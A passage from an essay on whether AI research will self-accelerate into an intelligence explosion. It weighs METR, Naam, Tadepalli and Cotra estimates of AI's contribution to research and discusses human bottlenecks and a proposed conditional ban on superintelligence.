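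He also warns against extrapolating past trends. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a formula to past population growth and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but it was a little over eight billion on that day.

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam tried to measure how far AI is from improving itself without help. In September 2026, Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose every improvement in AI leads to *r* further improvements of the same size, because the better AI helps with research. Each of those leads to *r* more, and the total is

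1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*),

as long as *r* is less than 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself. If Naam's estimate means that *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, the loop makes progress only 11% to 25% faster than it would be otherwise.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Six weeks after Naam's essay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much higher estimate. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI's help explained about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the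 next year.

In the simple model, *r* is the share of all current progress that comes from AI's help. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI supplies 0.8 out of 2, so *r* is 0.4. That is two to four times the reading of Naam's estimate above, but still well below 1.

METR's figures are very uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

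Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in the model he uses, progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research chips)^0.45.

To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive. But a company whose researchers became faster would also buy more chips for their experiments, and doubling both productivity and chips is enough to double progress. Tadepalli counts these extra chips and finds that less than half of the acceleration comes from AI. At the lower speed-up of 1.4, the acceleration is 0.4. If AI supplies half of that, it contributes 0.2 out of 1.4, so *r* is about 0.14, which is within the range we took from Naam.

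Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, draws the opposite lesson from a similar model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that better software is only one cause of progress, and labour is only one cause of better software. Doubling overall progress would therefore take a speed-up of perhaps four to nine times in the researchers' work. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, she puts the present speed-up at around ten. Anthropic's staff had informally guessed 12. Kwa (2026), also at METR, concludes only that AI has more than doubled researchers' output, and some of his colleagues dispute even that. His evidence is that Anthropic's programmers were adding eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021–24.

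The loop is real, but most estimates find it too weak to sustain itself. Whether *r* rises matters more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects progress in AI research to resemble progress in mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium problem in about three years. He reasons that AI research, like mathematics, has answers that a computer can check, so models can practise it thousands of times (summarised in Smith, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Patel's comparison seems right for tasks such as making a program run faster, but it is weaker for choosing what to investigate, which models still do poorly.

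Diminishing returns could make *r* fall again even as AI improves. But Thorstad and Naam are arguing against an explosion, not against superintelligence. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may pose little threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. As an example of growth too slow to count as an explosion, he notes that machine intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, but that is still within a generation. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, wrote in his introduction to it that the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" either way.

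If growth slows, machines may not pass people by a wide margin. If each further step of equal size takes twice as much work as the last, a millionfold increase in research yields only about 20 steps. Superintelligence could be 30 steps away, in which case diminishing returns would prevent it in practice. Nobody knows how many steps remain in the areas where machines are weakest, such as judging research ideas. Fewer remain in mathematics and board games, where machines already outperform people.

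### People as the bottleneck

Organisations usually change more slowly than their tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed at which AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving fast and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

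In September 2026, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the example of software companies. A year earlier, many people had expected these companies' output to explode once AI wrote nearly all of their code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they release software only somewhat faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. Narayanan thinks the same will happen in research, where people will hand AI every task they can specify and keep the essential work between tasks, which is hard to describe.

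This is good evidence that better AI doesn't immediately produce better results for society. It is weaker evidence that nobody can build a superintelligence, because a few companies can build one without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Inside those companies, people may remain a bottleneck only for as long as they choose to. Narayanan hopes they will remain one, and calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" because it lets people keep control. He worries about a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor.

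### Deciding not to build it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

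Russell signed too. He said that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. His signature is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of his slide. If only ingenuity and physics could stop superintelligence, asking governments to prohibit it would be pointless. His signature does fit his claim about what people *can* build, which leaves open whether they will. It also suggests that he finds the momentum less unstoppable than he did in 2022, or at least worth trying to stop.

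Developers sped up in the following year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR was examining his company, Anthropic, at the time and found it moving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

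Amodei may well have been sincere. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals and hardly delays the technology, so every company might prefer a general slowdown and still keep racing. An agreement binding them all would solve this problem, but reaching one depends on bargaining and trust. Better engineering can help only with checking compliance.

Governments would have some practical advantages in enforcing a ban, because a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, 15 halvings would reduce the power needed for a training run from a gigawatt to about 30 kilowatts, roughly what 30 American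 homes use. A ban on large data centres would slow this trend, because researchers need chips to find better methods, but it probably wouldn't stop it, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research as well. Tadepalli favours limits on the computing that companies use for research because of his results, while Narayanan would rather regulate the closed loop.

The statement's signatories asked for a conditional ban, which would delay superintelligence until its conditions were met. To prevent superintelligence permanently, governments would have to enforce a ban everywhere, without end. Other bans, such as those on editing human embryos, have lasted after someone broke them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison, and most countries kept their restrictions. But two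 edited children do not make it easier to produce thousands more, whereas someone who secretly built one superintelligence could copy it.
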